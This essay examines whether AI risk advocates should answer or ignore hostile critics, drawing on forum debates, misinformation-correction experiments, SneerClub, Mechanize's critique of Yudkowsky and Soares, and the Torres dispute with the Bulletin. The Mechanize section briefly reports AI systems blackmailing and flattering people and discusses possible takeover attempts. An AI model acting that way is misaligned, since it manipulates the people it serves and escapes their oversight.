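# Whether AI Risk Advocates Should Answer or Ignore Bad-Faith Critics

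## What counts as bad faith, and what responses are possible

AI risk advocates are people and groups who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing it will take deliberate work. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Many of the advocates' arguments were first developed on LessWrong, a forum at the centre of the self-described rationalist community. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. For years, people on both forums have disagreed about what to do about critics who mock them, question their motives or misstate their views. Both forums are open to anyone, so critics can follow that disagreement. In a critical article, Salon (2022) described the EA Forum as a space for EAs to talk to each other, but a journalist who commented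 there the same year pointed out that anything posted there can be quoted.

People can worry about AI without any interest in effective altruism (EA), but the two are hard to separate in practice because EA donors and organisations fund and staff much of the work on AI risk. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal (2024) put AI safety funding at about half a billion dollars, supporting dozens of organisations and hundreds of full-time employees. An attack on EA's honesty therefore also casts doubt on researchers whose salaries EA donors pay. Fraud by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor, gave critics of the whole network a real grievance to cite.

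### What the term means

Bad faith means arguing without caring whether one's claims are true or what the other side believes. A bad-faith critic would keep making a claim after learning that it was false, or keep attributing a view to an opponent who had plainly rejected it. Hostility and weak arguments don't establish bad faith, since a rude critic can be accurate and a critic who has misunderstood a technical point may still care about getting it right. A financial interest gives critics a reason to look harder for evidence that favors their side. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but people with money at stake often believe what they say, and sometimes they are correct. Sincere anger is the hardest to distinguish from bad faith, because it makes people careless with facts while leaving them convinced that they are right.

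EA Forum users disagreed in 2022 about whether a critic was acting in bad faith. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism had predicted that the movement would soon get more attention, and recalled the prediction six months later in *Media attention on EA (again)* (Wise, 2022). In the comments under the original prediction, one reader worried that newcomers searching for EA would find bad-faith articles first. The reader was thinking of Émile Torres, a critic who regards the movement as dangerous, and complained of sentences that were each defensible but together left a false impression. Another commenter doubted the label because "bad faith" suggested saying things one knows to be untrue. This commenter thought Torres surely believed the claims and was angry, "and anger biases".

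Another commenter asked why a writer's intentions should matter to readers, who can judge an article without knowing them. References to old quarrels only made this commenter more sceptical of the accusation. Someone replied by asking whether the commenter had ever talked to a person who misrepresented everything they said, or who implied they were wicked whenever they disagreed. I think this reply is good because it shifts the question from someone's inner state to conduct that anyone can observe.

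 Intent still matters to an advocate deciding whether to spend a week on an answer, since it affects whether the answer will change anything.

LessWrong users had a similar argument five years earlier. Soares had written that the expectation of good intentions is a public good, and that attacks on people's intentions use it up. Benquo (2017), in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, answered that conscious intent is the wrong thing to look for. Suppose a company tests versions of an advertisement until it finds the one that draws the most customers, and never asks why it works. Nobody has decided to lie, but nothing in the process favours true statements, so the company will probably end up making false ones. Outsiders can see the pattern in the published material without knowing anyone's thoughts. One commenter objected that accusations of bad faith are tempting because people can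 make them on thin evidence, and asked whether Benquo had met the standard of evidence demanded of Soares. Benquo conceded the point. People can therefore disregard the truth without planning to deceive, but showing that they do takes a record of conduct, and a single bad article is rarely enough.

### Whether hidden motives matter

In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack M. Davis favors dropping the phrase "bad faith." Davis starts from Wikipedia's definition, a gap between a person's apparent reasons and their real ones. By this definition, a soldier who waves a white flag and then fires is acting in bad faith, but a soldier in uniform who just shoots is not. Davis argues that such gaps are everywhere, because evolution rewarded people who could talk others into helping them, and the most persuasive falsehood is one the speaker believes.

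Davis points to how quickly people agree when they only want the right answer. If one friend remembers a concert as being on Thursday and the other has just read on the website that it is on Friday, they settle the disagreement immediately. Most disagreements that people care about last much longer, so Davis infers that something else is driving them. If that is right, refusing to talk to anyone with a hidden motive would rule out almost everyone.

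Davis recommends answering what the person said and treating motives as off-topic. When someone stonewalls, the other party can raise motives as a last resort, but should name a specific one. Davis imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist arguing before a regulator about whether a gas harms birds, when their real disagreement is about whether the factory should expand onto a wetland. It would help to name that disagreement, but not to make a general accusation of bad faith.

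The weak step in the argument is the one from long disagreements to hidden motives. A LessWrong reviewer pointed out that people who start from different assumptions can disagree honestly for a long time. When Davis shared *Assume Bad Faith* on The Motte, another discussion forum, a reader noted that arguments about software engineering or a purely hypothetical puzzle also get heated. Another LessWrong reader complained that Davis reads a private definition of bad faith into other people's sentences. A different reviewer thought the essay overlooked the purpose of "assume good faith", which is to keep two people's distrust of each other from escalating as they talk.

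The practical advice still mostly holds, because readers can check a claim whatever its author's motives, but it lacks a rule for when to stop responding. Davis offers a basis for one, writing that a merely biased person will often give way to a strong enough counterargument, while a conscious liar keeps lying until caught in front of an audience with power over them. How a critic handles a clear correction is therefore better evidence of bad faith than tone is.

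### Why so many of the critics are hostile

titotal, who is a sceptic of AI risk, gives a reason to be patient with unpleasant critics. Anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious motive to organise, raise money and prepare replies to objections. Anyone who finds the idea silly has no such motive and goes off to do something else. A good critique demands hours of reading and a grasp of the community's jargon, so the people who bother to write one usually have some further reason, such as moral outrage, political loyalty, money, personal dislike or the fun of mocking strange beliefs. Those motives tend to produce hostile or lazy writing.

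titotal illustrates this with Dave, who has never thought about religion. Two polite missionaries visit him with well-prepared arguments. He waits for atheists to knock too, and when none do he looks up an atheist forum, finds it crude, and concludes that God probably exists. His mistake is to treat the quality of the advocates as evidence about the question. On titotal's account, a student who compares polished AI risk organisations with their angriest online critics makes the same mistake.

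titotal says the argument does not show that the critics are right, since the people who warned about the ozone layer were the more motivated side and were correct. The argument also rests on examples, with no count of critics or their motives. One commenter doubted that careful researchers on either side would write nasty articles if they had less funding. Another said that some opponents of AI regulation may choose ridicule because it works better on voters than a rigorous paper would, in which case a shortage of motivation would not explain their hostility.

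titotal's account weakens the case for waiting for polite critics. In early 2024, a hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar drew long discussion and several replies from EAs. According to titotal, a careful academic paper by David Thorstad against the idea of an intelligence explosion got modest upvotes and a few comments at about the same time. titotal suggests picking the usable arguments out of hostile pieces, promoting good critiques, and paying neutral people to look into the question. The Forecasting Research Institute did the last of these when it paid skilled forecasters to study AI risk, and the forecasters put the danger much lower than EA insiders did.

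### Three hard cases

SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking the rationalist community, is open about its purpose, so by Davis's definition its members are in good faith, like the soldier in uniform. They are sneering, which means using mockery to lower a target's standing without trying to persuade the target. A particular post is also in bad faith if its writer doesn't care whether the claim is true. titotal, who used to post there, recalls that members preferred to say EA had bought a castle because it was funnier, although the building was technically a manor house, but also says that good arguments occasionally appeared there. An advocate can reasonably decline to debate the forum as a whole and still check a specific factual claim made there.

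The company Mechanize is a harder case. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models attempt tasks and receive grades, and sells them to leading AI labs, which use the grades to train their models. The company drew a backlash when it launched with the aim of automating all work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). In November 2025 its founders published a long attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to advanced AI, which would presumably ruin Mechanize's business.

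Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make three main arguments:

- Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable predictions about present systems. The incidents they cite as signs of "alien drives", such as blackmail and flattery, look like human failings.
- The book compares training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with unexpected desires. But evolution acts only on the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so the result should follow the training much more closely.
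- Engineers will not have just one try at making powerful AI safe. Systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, where people can find faults and fix them.

The founders also say the book's method is closer to theology than to science. This is hostile, but they quote the book at length, reproduce its list of evidence and give reasons an opponent can check. Their criticism is in good faith by the definition above, regardless of what the company stands to gain.

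Opponents did find claims to check. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. copied out the essay and inserted objections passage by passage, arguing that one chatbot's fixation on spirals is hard to call human, and that the absence of takeover attempts means little while no model is capable of one. After Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum in January 2026, a commenter attacked its evolution argument, saying that training does reach every parameter, but through a simple scoring rule and update rule that would easily fit into DNA. Other commenters discussed tone, which doesn't settle whether the evolution argument is sound. One saw "bad blood" in the founders' writing and over-the-top attacks on them from LessWrong. Another replied that Yudkowsky's own contempt for opponents made anger hard to avoid.

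A single article can't show whether a critic who misquotes is sincere or dishonest, but the critic's response to being corrected can. A LessWrong user called the Mechanize essay a high-quality critique and wondered why nobody there had discussed it. Someone on the advocates' side replied that the founders had a record of bad arguments and had "basically" used money from Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, to develop their startup. When pressed for a source, this person agreed that the funder had not knowingly paid for Mechanize and promised to edit the comment, but still suspected that salaries at the founders' previous employer had supported early work. The claim was misleading and damaging, but the person who made it was evidently sincere. A critic of AI risk who responds to a correction in the same way should also be judged sincere.

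### The cost of a wrong label, and the available responses

Advocates who mistake an honest critic for a dishonest one miss whatever that critic got right, and may never find out. They also teach other critics that careful criticism is wasted effort. Benquo complained that earlier, milder posts had drawn little response, and that people engaged only once the language grew harsher. Mistaking a dishonest critic for an honest one wastes time and hurts morale. Elmore (2024), in *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, quotes with approval a post saying that stressful criticism discourages people from taking public roles, and that not all of it is worth engaging with. But advocates can usually notice when they are wasting time and stop, which is a reason to make at least one honest attempt to read a critic's argument, even if they don't answer it publicly.

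Silence takes the least effort. It avoids amplification, which means spreading a hostile claim to people who would not otherwise have seen it, but it leaves the claim unchallenged for onlookers, who may form a view from the dispute without taking part. Advocates can reach some of them by publishing a clear account of their own views without naming the critic, as EA organisations preferred to do in 2022. This works less well when the critic has made a specific accusation, because readers who have seen it will notice that nobody has denied it.

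A factual correction addresses one checkable error and leaves the rest of the criticism unanswered. *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* demanded the retraction of an allegation of research misconduct and left the wider disagreement for a separate piece. A full rebuttal, like S.K.'s, answers the whole argument. It gives onlookers the most to judge by, but it takes far longer to write and can bury the important objection among minor ones.

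In a public debate, both sides can press each other on the spot, but the format favours quick speakers and may raise a critic's standing by treating them as a worthy opponent. A bet can be a small test of sincerity in a public exchange. Under the reposted Mechanize essay, one participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. The other replied that money won after a catastrophe is worthless, so the sceptic would have to pay first and collect later.

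A private conversation suits a critic who may be sincere but has become angry. In the 2017 dispute, a commenter asked to move to a video call, saying that empathy was easier when people could see each other's faces, and that written replies were either too short to cover the point or long enough to start a new quarrel. Another participant objected that the criticism raised questions the community had already begun to discuss in public. A call can clear up a misunderstanding between two people, but onlookers learn nothing from it unless one of the callers publishes the result.

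## The case for ignoring hostile critics

People who favour silence argue that a reply carries the accusation to new readers, that it takes time and draws further replies, that reading bad criticism makes people worse at judging good criticism, and that some critics have no interest in a discussion. Any one of these would give an advocate a reason to stay quiet in a particular case. Psychologists have run experiments on part of the claim about new readers, but the other three claims rest mostly on personal experience.

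### A reply spreads the claim

The Centre for Effective Altruism set out a policy of this kind in May 2022 in *EA will likely get more attention soon*, which Julia Wise wrote on behalf of communications staff there and at two other effective altruism (EA) organisations. Their advisers had told them not to repeat a misconception, even to deny it. An organisation would explain why the true claim matters without mentioning the false one. Wise expected to handle most unfair criticism by publishing pieces about EA's own views, without responding directly. Individuals who saw something they disagreed with might choose not to reply, since it might not be worth "fanning the flames". Wise suggested that those who did reply link to a source for curious onlookers.

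Correcting a false claim might make it more believable, because the correction repeats the claim and people tend to believe statements that feel familiar. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect. The danger should be greatest when people first meet the claim in the correction, as happens when a well-known organisation answers an obscure critic.

In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) investigated that question in three online experiments with 1,718 American adults. They picked twelve claims that few people had heard, six true and six false, and wrote fact-checks that repeated each claim with only a "TRUE" or "FALSE" tag. Some participants saw only the fact-checks, and a control group saw nothing. A week later, participants rated how much they agreed with statements that would make sense to someone who believed the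 claims. In the third experiment, participants also had to memorise dot patterns while reading, which should have made the corrections harder to remember.

| Experiment | Participants | Average score, saw nothing | Average score, saw only the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 371 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 939 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, easy patterns | 408 in all | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, hard patterns | | 5.11 | 5.08 |

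The scores run from 0 to 10 and cover only the false claims, so a higher score means reasoning more in line with a falsehood. The first experiment produced a small backfire. It vanished in the second, which had larger groups, and in the third the correction either helped or made no difference. Across all three experiments, the results were about nine times more likely if the correction had no effect. Ecker and colleagues called the general advice against repeating misinformation "unwarranted", although Lewandowsky had co-written some of it. They still advised against needless repetition and warned that a denial can reinforce a critic's framing. For example, an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" gets people thinking about taxes.

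Later experiments mostly had similar results. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, could not reproduce an earlier backfire effect with vaccine myths. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave 1,156 people invented news stories and found no evidence that corrections backfired by making the false claim more familiar, either immediately or after a week. They did find a possible exception when readers distrusted the correction. In one story, a city spokesperson denied that a stadium had caused the budget deficit, and one participant concluded that "it is probably due to the sports arena". The effect appeared in written answers but not on rating scales, so it may not be real. If it is, an outsider with nothing at stake would be better placed to deny an accusation than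 the organisation accused.

The researchers in these experiments decided who saw each claim, so they could measure whether people believed it but not how far it would spread. The experiments therefore can't rule out that answering an obscure post gets more people discussing the accusation, even if few of them believe it. Prike and colleagues accept this as a possible reason not to answer.

The second experiment by Ecker and colleagues also suggests that corrections mainly benefit people who have already seen the false claims. In that group, those who saw corrections scored 4.98 a week later, against 5.51 for those who did not. Corrections had no lasting effect on people who had never seen the claims. A reply is therefore most useful when much of its audience has already seen the accusation. CEA's rule makes sense for a blog post with fifty readers, but much less sense for an article in a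 national magazine.

### Replies take time and invite more replies

In the LessWrong post *Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish*, an AI safety researcher describes growing tired of arguing. After about five years of explaining AI risk to newcomers, the researcher had heard all the objections before and mostly avoided the subject in pubs and on planes. Those strangers meant no harm, and hostile critics presumably wear people out faster.

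The same post gives a reason to keep answering critics. Someone who makes a bold claim and ignores every careful response is wasting people's time, which is close to trolling. The researcher cites a rule of thumb that a useful argument needs a claim, a criticism, an answer to the criticism, and a criticism of that answer. If the person who made the claim never responds, the argument stops at the first criticism.

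How much of an answer people owe their critics depends on where they spoke and what they want. On a forum with downvotes they owe very little, because readers who find a criticism convincing can vote the original post down. People who want money or resources owe more. AI risk advocates usually want both, along with laws that would bind everyone else, so they have less excuse for silence than a hobbyist would. But someone other than the person under attack can answer. The researcher was grateful that newer members of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, could take over the explaining. For critics who keep replying because they have more free time, the researcher could suggest only that readers might get bored.

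A short dismissal can do more harm than saying nothing. A LessWrong user asked whether to respond publicly to a conference talk that had, in the user's opinion, misrepresented AI risk. One commenter had written detailed responses to such presentations, generally sending the speaker a draft first so that they could correct misunderstandings. The commenter thought partial or dismissive engagement was counterproductive. Another LessWrong user had interviewed AI experts about the risk, and readers had mostly brushed some of them off in the comments. According to the commenter, some of those experts came away thinking that people interested in AI risk were jerks who weren't worth engaging with. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, the dismissals alienated experts who had been willing to talk.

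An EA Forum user has argued that advocates can often answer a bad argument quickly by saying which fallacy it is and why, then moving on. That works if onlookers can see the mistake once someone points it out, but not with the LessWrong commenter's example of a person who ranks climate change above AI, because the reasons for disagreeing are not obvious and take a while to explain. An advocate without time for that explanation would do better to link to one or stay quiet.

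### Bad criticism damages the reader's judgment

An EA Forum post argues, mostly from its author's own experience, that reading bad criticism may be harmful even if nobody replies to it. The post counts criticism as bad if it seriously misrepresents its target, is badly reasoned or consists only of insinuation, but not if it is merely rude.

Reading hostile critics does damage gradually. Because the critics are unpleasant or plainly wrong, readers start to feel that their own position is the virtuous one. They merge many critics into a single "other side" with a combined view that perhaps none of the critics holds. Eventually they expect every new criticism to be useless and are too tired to take in a good one.

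Part of this is idea inoculation. Someone who first meets a weak version of an argument rejects it, and later dismisses stronger versions because they look similar. For example, a safety researcher might read twenty posts claiming that AI companies invented extinction risk to sell their products. When an economist then carefully argues that company money has skewed which risks people study, the researcher notices the resemblance and stops reading. A commenter on Wise's post had a similar worry about Émile Torres's articles, which raised a serious philosophical question, whether adding happy people to the world is good, alongside much less fair accusations.

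The author recommends limiting the time spent on bad criticism and not sharing it just to ridicule it. Like titotal, the author favours promoting good criticism and salvaging useful points from hostile pieces. But this advice is for people who want to improve their own work. As an exception, the author says that people trying to advance a project while critics attack it may need to engage with bad criticism a lot. Many AI risk advocates are in that position because their proposals need public support.

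The advice also relies on people to judge which criticism of themselves is bad. The author admits that bias could lead them to overlook the most frightening criticisms, and suggests asking friends with very different views for a second opinion. By the time the post appeared, about a year after its first draft, the author was less worried about the problem.

Idea inoculation can also be a reason to answer. One reader of the post wondered whether it explained part of the backlash against AI safety, because people who hear a third-hand snippet of the argument or watch unrealistic fiction are later reluctant to look at careful work. If so, advocates who leave a caricature unanswered risk making the public less willing to consider their real argument.

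### Some critics do not want a discussion

SneerClub, the Reddit forum for mocking rationalists, is the usual example. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* dates it to 2016 and reproduces the comment by Yudkowsky that the forum displays in its sidebar. Yudkowsky described what he saw as a standard internet phenomenon, in which people gather to pick on chosen targets and congratulate each other on good hits. He expected such clubs to attract bullies. His examples were RationalWiki, a sceptics' website, and a fan fiction forum that had disliked his Harry Potter novel, and he marked much of the account as guesswork. Some LessWrong users treat the sidebar as an admission that the description fits. A SneerClub moderator has said the forum quotes Yudkowsky sarcastically, which is plausible, since groups often adopt an opponent's insult as a joke.

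Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, was a regular target of SneerClub. In *Not the critic who counts*, from November 2017, he accused the group of taking sentences out of context to make nerds look like right-wing villains. He had hoped its members would at least discuss whether machines much smarter than humans are possible, and what principle would rule them out, but he never found them doing so. He decided that trying to appease them was pointless because they would sneer at anything he said.

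Eli Schiff, a commenter, objected that criticism doesn't have to be constructive or useful to its target, and that mockery has a place just as satire does. Schiff mostly disagreed with SneerClub's framing, but thought that one of its members might yet produce a substantive critique. Aaronson replied that he would happily read one. He added that people who seriously criticise a field tend to get drawn into it because its more thoughtful members want to talk to them, as had happened to him with the rationalists. This tendency may be another reason the critics who stay outside are so often hostile.

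Aaronson kept reading SneerClub for more than a year after that. In February 2019, he announced in *De-sneering my life* that he had stopped. He had been spending hours on the forum every week and lying awake wondering why two thousand strangers hated him. He called giving it up "a pure, unmitigated improvement" to his life, and noted that the members had begged him to stop reading. He still invited any member to comment on his blog, email him or meet him for chips and queso in Austin.

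Aaronson also wrote that SneerClub had adopted bad faith as an explicit principle. One commenter pointed out that he gave no evidence for this and told him to engage with the members' opinions. Others said they read SneerClub because they were upset by the "Culture War" threads, political discussions on a Reddit forum devoted to Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. They said users there upvoted white nationalist comments. One had argued against such comments for two years, given up, and started reading SneerClub for relief. Another admired Aaronson's work but had joined SneerClub because its criticism of the threads seemed right.

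Aaronson had looked through the threads because of SneerClub. He found appalling comments, but often also calm rebuttals of them, and he thought a place where that still happened might be worth preserving. But he had advised Alexander to separate the threads from the blog, and Alexander did. So the sneering had drawn attention to something its targets decided to change. Aaronson's experience is good evidence that reading a hostile forum every day can make its target miserable, but it doesn't show that he had nothing to learn from it. A friend less easily hurt could have checked the forum occasionally and passed on anything important.

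A LessWrong user later tried to start a dialogue by asking each community what it would tell the other to bridge the "worldview gap". The request called for earnest answers but allowed condescension. A SneerClub moderator removed the version posted there and came to LessWrong to call its users "obscenely delusional". One LessWrong user compared the question to asking chimpanzees why they are throwing dung at you, and another predicted that SneerClub's members cared about almost nothing except status. The user who had asked the question eventually retracted it. The most useful reply distinguished people who enjoy bullying from people who had picked up the bullies' account of LessWrong but would listen to someone who spoke to them directly. The exchange can't show how many people are in the second group, because both sides were insulting each other almost from the start.

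### Journalists hear from the detractors

One commenter under Wise's post called CEA's approach "noticeably harmful", arguing that if supporters won't talk to the media, journalists will talk to detractors instead. Another reported that the top three German search results for "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, were all very negative. Wise agreed this was a problem and said staff were working to make favourable pieces easier to find.

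Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, made the objection at length that December, after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX had filled the news with hostile coverage. CEA had argued since 2017 that it was usually better to avoid news coverage because it would distort EA's ideas. Arepo had helped run a hotel in Blackpool for people working on EA projects. On a friend's advice, the hotel turned away an *Economist* journalist who had seemed excited about it. The journalist wrote an article anyway, which ended with a neighbouring hotelier complaining about the noise.

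Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that avoiding journalists is a healthy norm, like not smoking. Almost everyone Habryka knew who had given an interview about the community regretted it, because the journalist had twisted their words. Other commenters had given interviews and were content with the results. One noted that it is easy to find inaccuracies in an article but hard to tell whether the article would have been worse without the interview.

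The objection applies most strongly to organisations that avoid both critics and journalists. An organisation can decline to answer a hostile essay and still spend an afternoon talking to a reporter, who then has more than the essay to work from.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has since moved in this direction. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, it said that by not advocating for or defending itself "we've let critics define us and lost ground in public discourse". It planned a larger communications team and "honest and positive messaging" for people outside the movement. The plan is still closer to telling effective altruism's own story than to rebutting critics, so it keeps part of the 2022 policy but drops much of the caution about publicity.

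The results so far provide little evidence about whether speaking up works. According to *Building sustainable momentum*, a 2026 progress report from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the communications team grew from one person to three in 2025, against a target of seven, and its work on EA's reputation outside the movement had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes". A survey in early 2025 found that people who had heard of EA mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year earlier, but CEA didn't claim credit for that.

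In May 2026 hbesceli, a former employee, objected to the new approach. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) asks what an organisation committed to positive messaging would do with unflattering facts about EA that are true and relevant. Its main example is the FTX scandal, which CEA's strategy treated largely as damage to EA's brand. But parts of EA's leadership had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so people had some reason to trust the movement less. The movement would have to become more trustworthy to regain that trust, while better communication could only repair its brand. hbesceli also feared that a steadily positive story would drive away the people who care most about the truth.

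CEA's head of growth commented on hbesceli's post, but only about growth. A communications professional defended the positive messaging, arguing that newcomers want to know whether EA can help them do good and aren't yet interested in an account of all its faults. That is reasonable for someone who has never heard of EA, but someone who has just read about Bankman-Fried already has a specific question and will notice if CEA's material avoids it.

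## The case for answering, and the dispute over Émile Torres

People who want to answer hostile critics care mainly about the onlookers, who greatly outnumber the people arguing and usually have less at stake. Few expect to change the critics' minds. Onlookers may take silence as guilt or contempt, and they may pass an unanswered claim on to journalists, academics and possible allies. People who doubt the claim may also keep quiet until somebody else objects.

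In October 2023, an EA Forum user wrote a rebuttal of a column about EA in the *Observer*, a British newspaper, after a friend shared the column on WhatsApp and liked it more than the user did. The user accepted that people who debate in public rarely persuade each other, but argued that far more people read such debates than join them, and that anyone who came across the column later could now find a response. One reader welcomed the idea but found parts of the rebuttal weak and was unlikely to share it because of its typos, which the user then fixed.

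A month later, JWS (2023) argued in *JWS's Quick takes* on the EA Forum that ignoring the critic Émile Torres had been a mistake. In the comments, a user called chinscratch said that some people share a critic's work because they think EAs have nothing to say in their own defence. Others take silence as contempt, which can make them angrier. Both reactions depend on onlookers knowing that the target has seen the claim, for example because a magazine asked for comment and got none.

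Another EA Forum commenter was more concerned about the press. When major outlets quote someone repeatedly, most readers assume the person is honest and worth taking seriously. A reader or editor who wants to check needs to find the other side's objections, which they can't do if the other side hasn't published any.

The hope that one objection will encourage others relies on what social scientists call a preference cascade. People hide an opinion because they think they are alone, then quickly voice it once someone else has gone first. But a public reply might also bring out people who had quietly agreed with the critic.

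### Experiments on answering science denial

In six experiments published in 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested whether replying to a science denier helps the audience. In their basic scenario, participants read about dysomeria, an invented disease, and learned that a vaccine was available and recommended. They then followed a public discussion in which someone argued against vaccination. In some versions nobody answered, while in others an advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the rhetorical technique behind the denier's claim, or did both.

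For example, a denier may say that vaccines should be 100% safe. An advocate can reply with facts about how safe vaccines are, or point out that no medical product could meet that standard. Schmid and Betsch found that participants had the least favourable attitudes to vaccination, and the weakest intentions to get vaccinated, when nobody answered the denier. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage. They found no evidence that combining the two worked better than using one, or that replying backfired.

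Later researchers mostly extended this work without repeating the comparison between answering and silence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes three more experiments with dysomeria, which tested whether outnumbering the denier or warning the audience beforehand helps. The researchers avoided recruiting science deniers because they are less willing than the general public to change their minds. People who favour answering critics make the same assumption about whom they can persuade.

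Other studies looked at how to reply. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023) found that a hostile tone made very little difference to how persuasive a rebuttal was. This is a reason not to dismiss a good rebuttal just because it is angry, although anger may have other drawbacks. Joking replies may be riskier, since *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (2025) found that answering with memes may be counter-productive. According to *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (2025), crisis communication researchers generally think that any response is better than none, but there is still little evidence about what makes a good user comment.

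Health officials who favour answering deniers worry, as do those who favour silence, about giving them too much attention. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* explains that the World Health Organization's European office recommends both kinds of rebuttal but advises speakers not to give the denier centre stage.

These results may not carry over to arguments about AI risk. Participants in the dysomeria experiments learned at the start that experts recommended the vaccine, so the advocate was defending an established position. Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so an AI risk advocate can't appeal to a consensus. Each side can also accuse the other of the same rhetorical technique. A sceptic accused of demanding impossible proof of danger, for example, may reply that the advocate demands impossible proof of safety. The findings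 are more useful for narrow, checkable claims, such as whether an author consulted a named scientist.

Whether a public reply helps also depends on how many people it introduces to the claim. Suppose a reply reaches 8,000 people who had seen an attack and 4,000 who had not, and that it corrects 10% of the first group and misleads 5% of the second. It would correct 800 people and mislead 200. At the same rates, a reply that reached 1,000 people who had seen the attack and 20,000 who had not would correct 100 and mislead 1,000.

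At these rates, the reply breaks even when it reaches two newcomers for every person who had already seen the attack. The 5% figure may be too pessimistic, since Ecker and colleagues found little sign of backfire. If the reply misled only 0.5% of newcomers, it would break even in the second case too. The calculation also counts all readers equally, although misleading one editor could matter more than misleading a hundred casual readers. Advocates can improve the ratio by choosing where to publish. A comment under the original article mostly reaches people who have seen the attack, while a post on the advocate's own forum may mostly reach people who have not.

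### Torres and the letter to the Bulletin

Torres used to work in the field they now criticise. According to the biography *Émile P. Torres*, much of their work concerned catastrophes that could cause human extinction. Their 2016 book *The End* covered threats from nuclear weapons to AI, and they began a philosophy PhD in Hannover in 2020. In 2023 the American magazine Current Affairs introduced them as a prominent critic of EA and longtermism in the interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*.

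Torres thinks people should care about the long-term future but reject longtermism, which in Torres's view may add to the dangers humanity faces. Much of their criticism concerns what longtermists neglect. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for Current Affairs, accepts that runaway global warming is unlikely but argues that climate change will still bring famines, mass migration, wars and ecological collapse. It objects to treating such suffering as minor just because humanity would probably survive it. With Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, Torres later popularised the term TESCREAL, which groups effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism with several older movements that hoped technology would transform humanity.

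In November 2022, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Torres (2022), *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, which criticised *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book advocating longtermism. Torres had written to climate scientists whom MacAskill thanked for advice, and accused him in the article of listing five experts whom nobody had consulted.

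John Halstead, who had worked on the book's climate research, gave his account in an open letter to Dawn Stover, the Bulletin's contributing editor for climate. Stover had asked MacAskill's side about the accusation before publication. They told her they had consulted four of the five. They had also contacted the fifth, who did not have time to give advice, but had listed that person in the acknowledgements by mistake. They promised to correct this in later editions. In all, they had sought advice from about 106 experts.

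The Bulletin kept the accusation in the article, added an editor's note with the denial, and then tweeted the accusation. Halstead asked for a correction and an apology. The Bulletin refused both, saying the note gave readers balance. According to Halstead, the Bulletin never explained why the tweet was acceptable.

If Halstead's account is right, Torres had found one real mistake and the Bulletin had published it as five. The letter offered to provide evidence about the other four experts but did not include it, so onlookers had to decide whom to trust. Even so, the Bulletin's defence is weak, because whether someone consulted a scientist is a question of fact, not a difference of opinion that a note can balance. An editor who doubted the denial could have said so, and an editor who believed it had no reason to leave the claim in place.

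Some onlookers did pick up the accusation. In *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?*, a discussion on the community website MetaFilter, someone repeated the claim about the five scientists as an amusing fact. This is only one example, but it shows how an accusation can spread further than an editor's note.

Someone on MacAskill's side also posted the denial under the article itself, where it could reach people who had just read the accusation. Another reader there challenged Torres's claim that longtermist writing gives a "rosy picture" of climate change by quoting Torres's own sources, one of which said climate change could destabilise society and put millions of people into poverty. But the reader agreed with Torres that MacAskill was wrong to think farming could survive fifteen degrees of warming in most regions. MacAskill had looked at the temperatures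 that kill crops, around 45°C, but heat of 30–34°C at flowering time can destroy most of the harvest. A hostile article can contain both a false accusation and a sound scientific objection, and a good answer should deal with both.

On the EA Forum, Johanna Eschment supported an apology but thought Halstead had weakened his case by overstating parts of it. The letter said that Torres's emails had made some of the scientists uncomfortable, but the scientist it linked to had just ignored the email. Eschment also thought it was unfair to accuse the Bulletin of simply lying when it had printed a note. Halstead replied that several other scientists had complained to him, and that the Bulletin had tweeted the claim after checking it. Another commenter tried to add an error to the list but named the wrong scientist, which Halstead pointed out.

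### Nanda's objection and Torres's account

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda downvoted the letter even though he was glad Halstead had written it. Nanda accused Torres of a history of bad-faith articles, misleading quotation and misrepresentation, and thought that discussing them on the forum took time and emotional energy for little benefit. He would rather never have heard about the article. He was sad that the post had more than 300 karma, the forum's measure of votes.

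Halstead replied that he was targeting the Bulletin, from which he had expected better. Nanda agreed that this was more useful than most discussions of hostile articles, but still doubted it was worth the distress. Another commenter, who had heard of Torres only once before, used the letter to warn contacts in Hannover, who later came across Torres's writing.

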